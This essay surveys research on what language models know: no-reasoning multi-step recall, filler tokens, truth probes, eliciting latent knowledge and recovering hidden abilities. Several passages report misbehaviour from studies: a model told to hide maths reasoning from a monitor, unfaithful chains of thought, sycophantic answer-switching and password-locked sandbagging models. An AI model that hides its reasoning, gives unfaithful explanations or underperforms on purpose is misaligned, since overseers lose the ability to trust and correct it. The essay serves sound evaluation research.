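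Much of the difficulty comes from having to recall one fact before looking up the next. When the prompt contained tables of all the necessary facts and repeated the question, Opus 4.5 answered every two-step and three-step question correctly, and more than three quarters of those with four steps. Models are also more accurate when they can recall several facts in parallel than when they must recall them one after another. Gemini 3 Pro got 89% of questions right when it had to add two recalled numbers, such as an age at death and an atomic number. When it had to name the element whose atomic number equalled a similar sum, its accuracy fell to 36%. Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 86% to 7%.

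OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can follow longer chains. In one question, the model has to identify the inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and give the element with that atomic number. Other versions lengthen the chain by replacing names with descriptions. Belgrade becomes the capital farthest down the Danube, then the Danube becomes the longest river through Ulm, and finally Ulm becomes Albert Einstein's birthplace.

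| Starting point named in the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Attempts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% | 20 |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% | 50 |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% | 50 |
| Albert Einstein | 20% | 0% | 20 |

All four versions have the same answer, so a tendency to guess that element would help equally with each. The fall from 100% to 20% therefore reflects the length or difficulty of the chain. The Danube and Ulm versions differ by only four answers out of 50, which could easily be chance. A single family of questions also can't establish a general limit.

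### Mathematics without written reasoning

In a similar test using mathematics, the problem supplies the premises. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats…*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) required models to answer two sets of problems immediately. One set contained 907 fairly easy competition problems, and the other contained generated arithmetic expressions with six to eight whole numbers between −99 and 99.

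Greenblatt first had to deal with memorised answers, the mathematical version of the shortcut problem. On well-known competition sets, Opus 4.5 gave 80% to 90% of the answers immediately and did about as well on hard problems as on easy ones. This suggests that it had memorised the answers, since calculation should fail more often on harder problems. On the new set, its accuracy did decline with difficulty.

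Filler text then raised Opus 4.5's scores without giving it any new information:

| Budget | Competition problems | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| Counting to 30 | 49.0% | 56.5% |
| Counting to 100 | 50.5% | 58.7% |
| Counting to 300 | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| Counting to 1,000 | 51.5% | 55.5% |
| Counting to 3,000 | 50.2% | Not tested |
| Written reasoning, 12,000 tokens | 90.6% | Not tested |

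On the competition problems, filler closed at most about a seventh of the gap between answering immediately and reasoning in writing. We would expect a modest gain because filler adds only parallel computation.

Repeating the question worked about as well. Five copies of each competition problem raised Opus 4.5's score to 51.2%, and ten copies of each arithmetic problem raised it to about 60%. Repetition may help partly because a model reads from left to right, so it processes the start of the first copy without access to the end, but it can use the whole first copy when it processes the second.

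Filler might also help just by changing the wording of the prompt, perhaps by making a careful answer seem more appropriate. Greenblatt's results suggest that this is not the whole explanation, because counting, rows of dots and meaningless Latin all gave similar gains, and the gains rose fairly smoothly with the filler's length. The results don't show which calculations the model does during the filler, and Greenblatt leaves open whether filler helps with anything other than arithmetic.

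The benefit depends on the model. Greenblatt notes that models released before 2024 could not use filler, and found the earliest measurable gain in Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4.1 gained little or nothing. Gemini 3 Pro improved from 53% to 68% on arithmetic when the prompt repeated the problem, but fell to 32% with filler. A tester who tried only counting as filler would have concluded that extra computation made Gemini worse. It is better to compare several kinds of filler on practice questions, then use one of them on the test questions.

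### How quickly the ability has grown

Accuracy depends on how hard the chosen problems are, so researchers also express this ability as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for problems the model solves half the time. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, from December 2025, Greenblatt estimated Opus 4.5's horizon for mathematics without written reasoning at 3.5 minutes and found that the best models' horizon had been doubling about every nine months. The 3.5-minute figure is rough because Opus 4.5 itself estimated how long a strong high-school competitor would need for each problem.

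On that trend, the horizon would have reached about seven minutes by September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute measured 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra that month, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute and Greenblatt may not have used the same problems or estimates of human time, so their figures are not strictly comparable. But the institute's measurements show a more than eightfold increase between the two models, which would take over two years at the earlier rate.

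*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) covers 37 sets of tasks, most of which call for a short immediate answer. Astra scored at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of them, but the size of the improvement varied widely:

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Lookups in several steps | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 64% | 89% |
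| Visual pattern puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 1% | 55% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen number puzzles | 3% | 15% |

Astra made no mistakes on the lookup task, which had up to ten steps. Some of its advantage in the table may come from the prompt. The researchers told Astra to operate in "immediate-recall mode", an instruction earlier models had not received, and took one answer per question instead of eight. They confirmed that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. Filler still helped where there was room for improvement. Counting to 500 raised Astra's score in competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, but counting to 10 lowered its score by 14 points on a set of strategic problems with numerical answers.

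Astra did so well on ten of the task sets that the researchers could no longer reliably estimate its time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. They estimate the horizon by fitting a curve that falls as tasks get longer, and their suite had too few long tasks that Astra failed. The 31 short-answer sets alone gave a horizon of two and a half hours. The researchers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, assumed Astra would fail them all, and got 19 minutes. Their final estimate is between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes.

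An estimate that drops from hours to minutes because of imaginary data should be treated with caution, although it is reasonable to assume that Astra would fail at least some day-long tasks without writing anything down. The required success rate matters even more. With the same imaginary tasks included, the length at which Astra succeeds 80% of the time is only about a minute and a half. A horizon measured on one kind of task also doesn't apply to other kinds. Astra answered the question that starts from Einstein correctly one time in five, though someone who knew the relevant facts could answer it in less than two minutes.

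The cause of the jump is uncertain. Raschka, who writes about machine learning, discusses rumours that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers more than once for each token. If it is, looping could help with the storage problem that Balesni and colleagues described, because a model that finds an intermediate name in a late layer could use the facts stored in earlier layers when those layers run again. However, OpenAI says Astra's serial depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so a large increase in the number of steps can't explain the improvement, and Astra must be using the available steps better.

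### Reading the reasoning and removing it

When a model writes "Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon" before it answers, the sentence may not show how it found the answer. The model may have found the answer in a single forward pass and then written the sentence because training rewards explanations. It may also leave out something that affected its answer. OpenAI found this with Astra in a test on health questions involving a patient's opinion. A change to the prompt shifted the model's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that seemed unrelated to the change.

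In an example from OpenAI's system card, the chain of thought is even less connected to the computation. OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything except the question. Astra answered correctly, but its chain of thought described sunlight on a wooden desk, a ceramic mug and dust in the air, so nobody could have found the source of the answer by reading it. The question may require recalling only one fact, though, so the example doesn't show whether Astra could do a long derivation while writing about something else.

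For harder problems, the written steps do seem to be necessary. OpenAI gave Astra mathematics problems that normally took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens, and told it to solve them secretly while working on a programming task. Astra could solve them, but a monitoring program that read its reasoning and actions detected the mathematics every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't hide reasoning of this length in text about something else.

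To find out whether a model needs its written reasoning, a tester has to remove it. If the model still answers "radon" when it must respond immediately, it didn't need the written steps for that question. If it fails, the tester can replace the reasoning with filler of the same length. Success with filler would mean that the model needed more computation but not the written results. Failure would suggest that it needed the content of the steps, provided the filler itself doesn't hurt performance.

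A model that can answer without its written reasoning may still use that reasoning when it is there, just as a person who can do a sum mentally may still rely on paper. Removing the reasoning therefore doesn't show whether the model used it. To test that, the tester can alter a step and let the model continue. If the written age changes from 86 to 79 and the answer changes from radon to gold, the model used the number it read. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the written age or corrected the error.

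## What does it show when an outside program reads an answer from a model's internal states?

A tester who can see a model's internal states can look there for answers that the model never writes down. For example, a probe applied to the internal states of the chatbot that declines all questions about medicines may correctly classify "this drug thins the blood" as true. Algorithmic knowledge (X) then holds for the chatbot and the probe together, not for the chatbot alone, because the algorithm that answers "Yes" includes the probe.

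How much of the answer comes from the chatbot depends on what the probe itself computes. A large enough probe could work out from the internal states which drug the sentence mentions, then look it up in a list it memorised during its own training. At the other extreme, the chatbot may already have computed a number that is high for true statements and low for false ones, and the probe only has to check it. Most probes fall between these extremes, so we need a measure of what a probe of limited ability can get from a given state.

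### Information for a limited reader

Claude Shannon's information theory measures how much an ideal reader with unlimited computation could learn about one thing from another. Shannon information therefore has the same fault as implicit knowledge (K), because it counts an encrypted message as fully informative to an eavesdropper who can't decrypt it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces the ideal reader with a family of permitted readers, written V. For example, V might contain every linear probe, which multiplies each number in the state by a weight and adds up the results.

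Each reader gives a probability to every possible value of the property Y that we want to know. If it gave probability *p* to the correct value, its loss is −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. That is 0 bits for certainty, 1 bit for a probability of one half and about 3.3 bits for one tenth. H<sub>V</sub>(Y) is the lowest average loss that readers in V can achieve without seeing the state, and H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X) is the lowest they can achieve after seeing it. (X here stands for the state, not for algorithmic knowledge.) The usable information is the difference:

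> I<sub>V</sub>(X → Y) = H<sub>V</sub>(Y) − H<sub>V</sub>(Y | X)

The definition requires that readers can ignore the state, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible reader, usable information equals Shannon information.

Suppose a model reads sentences such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Australia". An early layer records whether the city matches the country and whether the sentence contains "not". Four kinds of sentence are equally common:

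| City matches country | Contains "not" | The sentence is |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | True |
| No | No | False |
| Yes | Yes | False |
| No | Yes | True |

Without seeing the state, a reader can only give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of 1 bit. The state determines whether the sentence is true, so it contains 1 bit of Shannon information about truth. But a linear probe can't extract that bit, because a match makes half the sentences true and the other half false, and no single weight on a match works for both halves. The best the probe can do is assign a probability of one half every time, so the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

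Now suppose the next layer combines the two records into a single number that indicates truth correctly 90% of the time, and discards the originals. A linear probe can read this number and assign 90% probability to the answer it indicates. The probe's average loss is 0.9 × 0.15 + 0.1 × 3.32, or about 0.47 bits, so the usable information is 0.53 bits. Shannon information has fallen from 1 bit to 0.53 because the new number is sometimes wrong. The layer has therefore increased the information a linear probe can use, even though no processing of the state can increase its Shannon information about truth.

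Xu and colleagues point out that decryption has the same effect. They also note that usable information can differ by direction, since multiplying two large primes is much easier than recovering them from their product. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) applies the idea of usable information to neural networks, where a state may contain a lot of information but little that a simple outside program can use.

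The family V therefore limits how much computation the outside program can do. If a linear probe succeeds, the model has probably done most of the computation needed to get the answer, but if only a large network succeeds, that network may have computed the answer itself.

### How much structure can a limited learner find?

Usable information is always about a chosen property, such as truth. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, instead measure how much structure of any kind a learner with limited computation can find in a body of data. They consider all programs that can assign probabilities to the data within a time limit T. For each program, they add its length in bits to the average number of bits needed to encode the data using its predictions. The program with the smallest total is P*, and it defines two quantities:

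- The epiplexity of the data is the length of P*.
- The time-bounded entropy of the data is the average number of bits needed to encode them using P*.

Regularities worth describing go into the program, and whatever the program can't predict stays in the encoded data. A repetitive text has little entropy and little epiplexity. Random digits have high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program that treats all digits as equally likely predicts them as well as any other program.

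Finzi and colleagues tested this on cellular automata, rows of cells that are each on or off and that change step by step according to a fixed rule. They trained language models to predict what a row of 64 cells would look like after 48 steps:

| Rule | How training went | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | Quickly reached the best possible predictions | Low | Low |
| 30 | Made no progress | High | Low |
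| 54 | Kept improving as computation increased | Medium | High |

All three rules are short and deterministic, so an observer with unlimited computation could predict every row exactly. To a learner with limited computation, rule 30's output looks like noise, while rule 54's contains patterns worth learning.

A rough estimate of epiplexity is the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss. The estimate is high if training keeps reducing the loss for a long time. It measures roughly how much structure the model has absorbed, but not which facts, or whether the model can use them to answer a question. To test a model on a particular statement, a tester still needs to read its internal states or ask it.

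### Training a truth probe

A typical truth probe is simple. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, train theirs as follows:

1. Collect statements whose truth is known, such as 1,594 sentences of the form "The city of Paris is in France", half of them false.
2. Give each statement to the model and record its internal state at one layer, at the final token. In Llama 3.1 8B, this state is a list of 4,096 numbers.
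3. Using 70% of the statements, find 4,096 weights that make the weighted sum high for true statements and low for false ones. These weights are called a truth direction.
4. Score the other 30% of the statements with the same weights.

The usual measure of success, AUROC, is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5, a perfect probe gives 1, and a probe that always scores false statements higher gives 0.

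In Llama 3.1 8B, this probe was nearly perfect on ordinary statements about cities from the fourth of 32 layers onward, but between layers 4 and 10 it got almost every negated statement backwards, scoring "Paris is not in Australia" as false. We would expect this from a probe that had learned whether the city matches the country. In the middle layers, the probe also worked on negated statements, which suggests the model had by then combined the match with the "not". If Poulis and colleagues had tested only ordinary statements, they could have mistaken the early probe for a detector of truth.

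### Could the probe have learned the answers itself?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check whether a probe does the work itself. They trained probes to read parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the states of ELMo, an early language model. They then gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. ELMo could not have learned the random tags, so a probe could get them right only by memorising them word by word. The selectivity of a probe is the difference between its two accuracies:

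| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 points |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 points |

The two probes did equally well on real parts of speech, but the neural network could learn almost any labelling, so its success is weaker evidence of what ELMo encodes.

This control has flaws. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control gives "love" the same tag everywhere, although the word can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that probes were much worse at learning random tags from a model with random weights than from a trained model. Accuracy on the control task therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can identify each word from the model's states, not only on the probe's ability to memorise.

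Researchers still use random labels, but now adapt them to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests whether probes can tell successful from failed states in a chain of thought. A probe might do this by detecting how far along the chain a state is, so one control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels scored an average of 0.28 higher than these controls in one model and 0.26 higher in another.

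For a truth probe, the tester should also attach the control's random labels to something that recurs across statements, such as the city, and keep them the same in training and testing. If the labels are attached to whole statements that each appear only once, no probe can predict the label of a new statement, so every probe will pass the control.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the model's states encode the property. But the early probe for statements about cities could also have high selectivity, because the states do encode the match between city and country. Random labels can expose a probe that memorises, but not one that reads the wrong property. To detect the wrong property, the tester needs statements that have one property but not the other, such as negated ones.

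### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A model's states may contain information that doesn't affect its answers. Researchers test for this by changing the states and checking whether the output changes. They can remove the direction that a probe uses (ablation), add more of it (steering) or swap in a state from another input (patching).

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a clear case of unused information. Probes could read each bracket's nesting depth from the states of small networks trained on sequences of balanced brackets, but removing the directions that the probes used had almost no effect on what the networks did. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in an image model that counts objects, probes could read the count from certain last-layer states, but swapping those states changed nothing. Swapping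 certain middle-layer states changed the model's answer, although probes could read little about the count from them.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B along truth directions while it judged answers to 1,024 factual questions. They measured how much more probability the model assigned to the correct answer than to a wrong answer of the same type. Most directions that were specific to one kind of truth slightly increased the correct answer's advantage. A general direction, which could separate true from false across many kinds of statement, slightly reduced it. A direction can therefore be good for detecting truth without helping the model answer correctly.

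*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by breaking a truth probe down into smaller features of the model's states. Features chosen partly for how active they were changed the model's behaviour in 17.6% of cases, nearly three times as often as the features that most closely matched the probe's direction.

If removing a direction has no effect, the model may still be using another copy of the information. Ying and colleagues found several mutually perpendicular directions that each separated true from false statements, so removing one would leave the others. For this reason, *Refit the Probe* (2026) rejects removing a single direction as a test of whether a model needs the information. The tester should train a new probe after the removal to check that the information is gone.

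Interventions can also fail for technical reasons. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), an attempt to steer a model's answer failed a preset check, so the researchers drew no conclusion from it. A later, exploratory intervention strongly affected which answer the model mentioned next in its chain of thought, but the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the intervention. A probe that seems to read a model's conclusion may therefore be reading only the answer the model is about to mention.

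### Do truth probes work on new kinds of statement?

A truth probe is most useful for statements that the tester can't check, and these will often differ from the statements used to train it. Studies disagree about how well probes work on new kinds of statements. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth directions for different tasks were close to perpendicular and that probes often failed on new tasks, although probes trained on one set of factual questions did work on other sets. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that probes trained on simple factual statements classified answers to exam questions better than probes trained on the exam questions themselves.

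Ying and colleagues explain how both findings can be right. They trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fiction, and ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. But these probes did little better than chance at detecting sycophancy, in which the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all five kinds and sycophancy together worked on all of them. So a general truth direction existed, but training on one kind of statement did not find it.

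The sycophancy result depends on what counts as a lie. The researchers counted an answer as a lie if the model switched to it after a user with, say, a doctorate in mathematics suggested it. But the user may have persuaded the model. In that case, the model would not have thought its new answer was false, and a truth probe should not have flagged it.

The table compares each probe's scores on familiar and unfamiliar kinds of material. The middle column gives the score on new examples of the kind the probe was trained on.

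| Training material | Same kind | New kind | Score on the new kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions, facts, logic and fiction (Llama 3.3 70B) | Above 0.95 | Sycophantic answers | 0.62 |
| Statements about how many of two cities are in a country (Llama 3.1 8B) | Nearly 1 | The same with five cities | 0.57 |
| A model's own answers to trivia questions (three small models) | 0.69–0.76 | Its answers to other general questions | 0.68–0.74 |
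| A model's own answers to trivia questions (three small models) | 0.69–0.76 | Its answers about obscure subjects | 0.57–0.68 |

The second row comes from Poulis and colleagues. A model can judge a statement about two cities by checking each city separately, but with five cities it has to count. A probe trained on five-city statements scored 0.82 on them, so their truth was partly readable, but not along the direction learned from two-city statements. On three-operation calculations, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13, even a probe trained on them scored only 0.59 when the prompt asked whether the statement was correct.

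Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could judge these statements themselves. If a model can't do a calculation in one forward pass, there may be no result for the probe to find. Asking the model to judge each statement immediately would help show whether the probe is poor or the result is missing.

The last two rows come from Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*. To keep probes from relying on an answer's length or style, they added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained probes to detect whether that word was appropriate. Each word followed right and wrong answers equally often. These probes outperformed ordinary probes on new question sets in five of six comparisons.

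Bhandari and colleagues say that this balancing removes shortcuts based on the answer alone, but it leaves others. If short answers are usually right, then "True" will usually be correct after a short answer and "False" after a long one, and a neural network can learn that combination. The results on new question sets are better evidence than the balancing, although the same shortcut might work there too.

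None of these probes is reliable enough to settle what a model knows about a single statement. The evidence also comes only from open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. Outsiders can't run such tests on the strongest models of 2026, because the developers don't release their weights.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

The hardest case is a model that has worked out something people can't check. The Alignment Research Center made this into a research problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a proposed plan and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People approve plans whose predicted footage looks good.

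Some plans would let a thief take the diamond after tampering with the camera so that it still shows the diamond in place. To predict this footage, the predictor has to take the tampering into account. People who see only the footage would approve the plan, so the system has a second part, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the vault?" People train the reporter on cases simple enough for them to know the right answer.

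Training could produce either of two reporters:

- The direct translator finds what the predictor's states indicate about the diamond and puts it into words.
- The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the footage, and says that.

The direct translator and the human simulator both give the right answer whenever people can tell what happened. They do equally well on every training example, so the developers can't tell from the training results which one they have. If people mislabel a few examples, the human simulator does better because it reproduces their mistakes. After a theft that leaves no visible sign, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is there.

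Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies and describe a case where each could fail. Developers could favour simpler reporters, but if the predictor represents the world as atoms, translating its states into talk of diamonds may be more complicated than imitating a person. They could favour faster reporters, but the direct translator may have to read an enormous number of the predictor's variables. They could have the person who planned the tampering label the examples, since that person knows what happened. But a reporter could then imitate a better-informed person and still miss tampering that no person would understand.

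These cases show that the remedies aren't guaranteed to work. They don't show that training would usually produce a human simulator, because Christiano and colleagues deliberately reject any method that fails in even one plausible case. The same problem applies to a truth probe, because its labels also come from statements people can check. It may learn to detect what people believe instead of what is true.

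One response is to train without labels. EleutherAI's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes work that builds on Contrast-Consistent Search, a method published by Collin Burns and colleagues that looks for a direction that gives opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation. Consistency doesn't rule out the human simulator, though, because a person who believes the diamond is in the vault also denies that it is gone.

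Christiano and colleagues say they have no formal definition of "knows", but they offer informal signs that together make a strong case that a model knows a fact. The most important sign is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact and the model performs better as a result. A model can show this sign without answering any question, but the information must be present and the model must use it. Probes and interventions try to establish both.

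They don't use the terms K and X, but we can compare their notion with both. In the table, the predictor's data determine every fact in question, and the predictor can't break the code.

| | Meaning of an encrypted message | Hidden theft, with a human simulator | Hidden theft, with a direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit knowledge (K) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Knows" by the signs that Christiano and colleagues list | No | Yes | Yes |
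| Algorithmic knowledge (X) of predictor and reporter together | No | No | Yes |

Their sense of "knows" is narrower than K because it leaves out consequences that the predictor never works out. It also differs from X because the predictor can "know" about the theft while the reporter denies it. In these terms, the problem is to build a reporter so that the predictor and reporter together have X for every fact that the predictor "knows" and people ask about.

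### Why a failed reading does not prove absence

If a tester has tried every probe they can think of and none has found a fact, that doesn't prove the fact is missing, and cryptography explains why. A pseudorandom generator is a program that turns a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. No program that runs in polynomial time can tell the longer string from truly random digits with more than a negligible advantage. Such generators exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but modern cryptography relies on them.

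If a generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits, the output contains at most 128 bits of Shannon information. Finzi and colleagues prove that to a polynomial-time observer, the output of such a generator has almost as much entropy as a truly random string of the same length, and almost no structure to learn. Someone could use such a string to scramble a fact and store the result in a model's weights. The weights would then contain the fact in the sense that an ideal reader could recover it, but no efficient reader without the seed would do noticeably better than guessing, even with a larger probe or more training examples.

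If the model uses a fact, some efficient program must be able to read it from the internal states, because the model's own computation does. The tester may still fail to find such a program. There is no obvious reason why ordinary training would scramble facts, so a failed probe more often means that the tester chose the wrong layer, had too few examples, or was looking for a fact that is missing than that the fact is scrambled.

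A tester can still establish a narrower negative result. Xu and colleagues prove that, for a suitably limited family of readers, usable information can be estimated from a sample with a known margin of error, which typically halves when the number of examples quadruples. With enough statements, a tester could therefore show that linear probes can extract almost no information about truth from a given layer, although other readers might extract more.

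## Does further training reveal an ability or create one?

Suppose a teacher reminds Ola that a prime has no divisors except 1 and itself, and from then on she tests every number up to 10,000 correctly. She must already have known how to divide, because the reminder doesn't explain it. If she had needed a month of lessons, the lessons might have taught her everything she can now do. Further training of a language model could likewise reveal an ability or create one. Training changes the weights, so a correct answer afterwards shows that the new model has algorithmic knowledge (X), which the old one may have lacked.

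A model's answer after further training is also evidence about the old model if the training taught too little to explain the gain. We can treat "train on these four examples, then ask" as a single procedure that takes the old weights as its data. It can serve as a reference procedure if the answers come from those weights and not from the examples. To check this, a tester can give the same training to a model that lacks the ability. If that model improves as much, the training probably created the ability. The studies below don't use the terms of algorithmic knowledge, but several include such a check.

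### Models with a password

To find out whether training reveals hidden abilities, researchers need models whose hidden abilities they already know. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) built such models in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They trained models that were good at a task to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The password gives no help with the task and doesn't change the weights, so researchers can measure what the model can do by including the password, and what an ordinary user would see by leaving it out.

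They then trained the locked models on correct solutions, without using the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers dozens of academic subjects, required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a written solution is more informative than a single-letter answer, and harder to memorise.

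One solved problem can't teach a model to program, so these gains must come mostly from abilities the model already had. Demonstrations in one area could also unlock abilities in another, even when the two had different passwords. This is further evidence that the model already had them, because a solution to a programming problem contains no geometry.

Recovery was incomplete or failed in several cases:

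- When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked models did better than Llama 7B but often stayed far below their hidden level, however many demonstrations they received.
- When the task was to explain mistakes in code, training on good explanations never restored the full performance, probably because the model could not imitate them well.
- When the researchers rewarded correct answers instead of giving demonstrations, the result depended on how often the locked model was already right. A model that imitated a very weak one on mathematics produced too few correct solutions to reward.

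These models may also be easier to unlock than a model that hides an ability for some other reason. The researchers added the lock late, by fine-tuning. In a small experiment with models that had the lock from the start of training, unlocking took two to four times as many examples. The training that added the lock also taught the larger models to imitate good answers when the password was present, which may have kept the ability easy to recover.

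### No single method works on every model

Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, compared ways of recovering hidden answers from four altered Mistral models. Two had a password lock. The other two were "circuit-broken", meaning that extra training had also made their internal states differ when the password was absent, to make the ability harder to recover. The table gives their accuracy without the password:

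| Method | Locked, base model | Locked, chat model | Circuit-broken, base model | Circuit-broken, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin the response with a phrase that commits the model to answering correctly | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Put five solved examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Add random noise to the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tune all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
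| Fine-tune a small adapter | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Fine-tune selected attention heads | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that developers train while the original weights stay fixed. On both locked models, the two methods that change no weights did as well as, or better than, every kind of fine-tuning, at least approximately. But on the circuit-broken base model, five examples in the prompt recovered far less than fine-tuning did. A tester who had tried only full fine-tuning on the locked chat model would have seen 18% and might have concluded that the model had little hidden ability.

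Fine-tuning on a few demonstrations also gave erratic results. For the locked base model, five runs of full fine-tuning averaged 28%, with a standard deviation of 17 points. This is less surprising if multiple-choice questions need hundreds of demonstrations, as they did in 2024. A tester should therefore try several methods and repeat any that involve randomness.

### How much did the training teach?

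Most models have no password, so a tester needs another way to tell how much of a gain came from the training itself. One option is to limit how many weights training can change. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, Donoway and co-authors found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of weights closed 95% of it.

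A hundred 32-bit numbers hold at most 3,200 bits, as much as 400 characters of plain text. That is too little to hold a course in arithmetic or science, so most of what the improved model can do must come from the weights that training didn't change. The argument is weaker for the 95% figure, because 10,000 such numbers could hold 40,000 characters, enough for many facts. Part of the gain may also come from better formatting. A model that produces correct answers in a format the grader doesn't accept will score badly until training corrects the format.

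Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure the information that training adds instead of the space available for it. They imagine two people, Alice and Bob, with identical copies of a model and the same list of questions. Only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, using the model's predictions to compress each one, and after each answer both of them train their copies on it. If the model gave the correct answer probability *p*, sending it costs −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, so the answers become cheaper to send as the model improves. The excess description length (EDL) is:

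> EDL = total cost of sending *n* answers during training − *n* × average cost of a new answer after training

Suppose two models train on 100 questions with four options each. Both start by guessing, at 2 bits per answer, and both end at 0.2 bits per new answer. The first drops to 0.2 bits after 10 questions, so encoding the answers takes 10 × 2 + 90 × 0.2 = 38 bits, and its EDL is 38 − 100 × 0.2 = 18 bits. The second improves steadily from 2 bits to 0.2, so encoding the answers takes 110 bits, and its EDL is 90 bits. The two models have the same scores before and after training, but the second took in five times as much information. If the answers were random, training on them wouldn't help with new questions, and the EDL would be about zero.

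In the experiments that Donoway and colleagues summarise, adapters began to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trained weight when the model already had the ability, and at more than 1 bit when training had to teach it. The best support for the measure comes from a case where the researchers knew what the model had learned because they had first taught it a skill, such as multiplication. That earlier training reduced the information that later training needed by a factor of 10 to 100. *Bits That Count*, the companion paper with the experiments, reports that a few bits from a single example can often unlock a large part of a model's best performance.

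EDL depends on the training method, so a tester can compare two values only if the method was the same. A low value may also mean that training failed, or that the model learned a rule that applies to few questions. If a rule saves one bit on 1% of questions, the average saving is only 0.01 bits per question, even if those are the questions the tester cares about.

The measure is also a poor guide to single facts. If a village could have rebuilt its bridge in any of 100 years, telling a model the right year takes less than 7 bits, even if the model had no idea before. A small number of bits is therefore good evidence that an ability already existed only when training improves performance broadly.

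Training without human labels avoids some of these problems. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained this way can match or exceed models trained with human labels on a variety of tasks. No person supplied the right answers, so the training can't have copied them into the model, although the model may still have improved through practice.

### Recovering facts that training was meant to remove

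Researchers have a better test for single facts, which they developed to evaluate unlearning. Unlearning is training that aims to remove certain facts from a model, such as facts that would help someone build a weapon, while leaving the rest of its knowledge intact. If the model then fails to give a fact, the fact may be gone or just harder to reach. Training the model on that same fact can't show which, because it would teach the fact again.

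Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid this problem by retraining on some of the removed facts and testing on others:

1. Choose facts that nobody could infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
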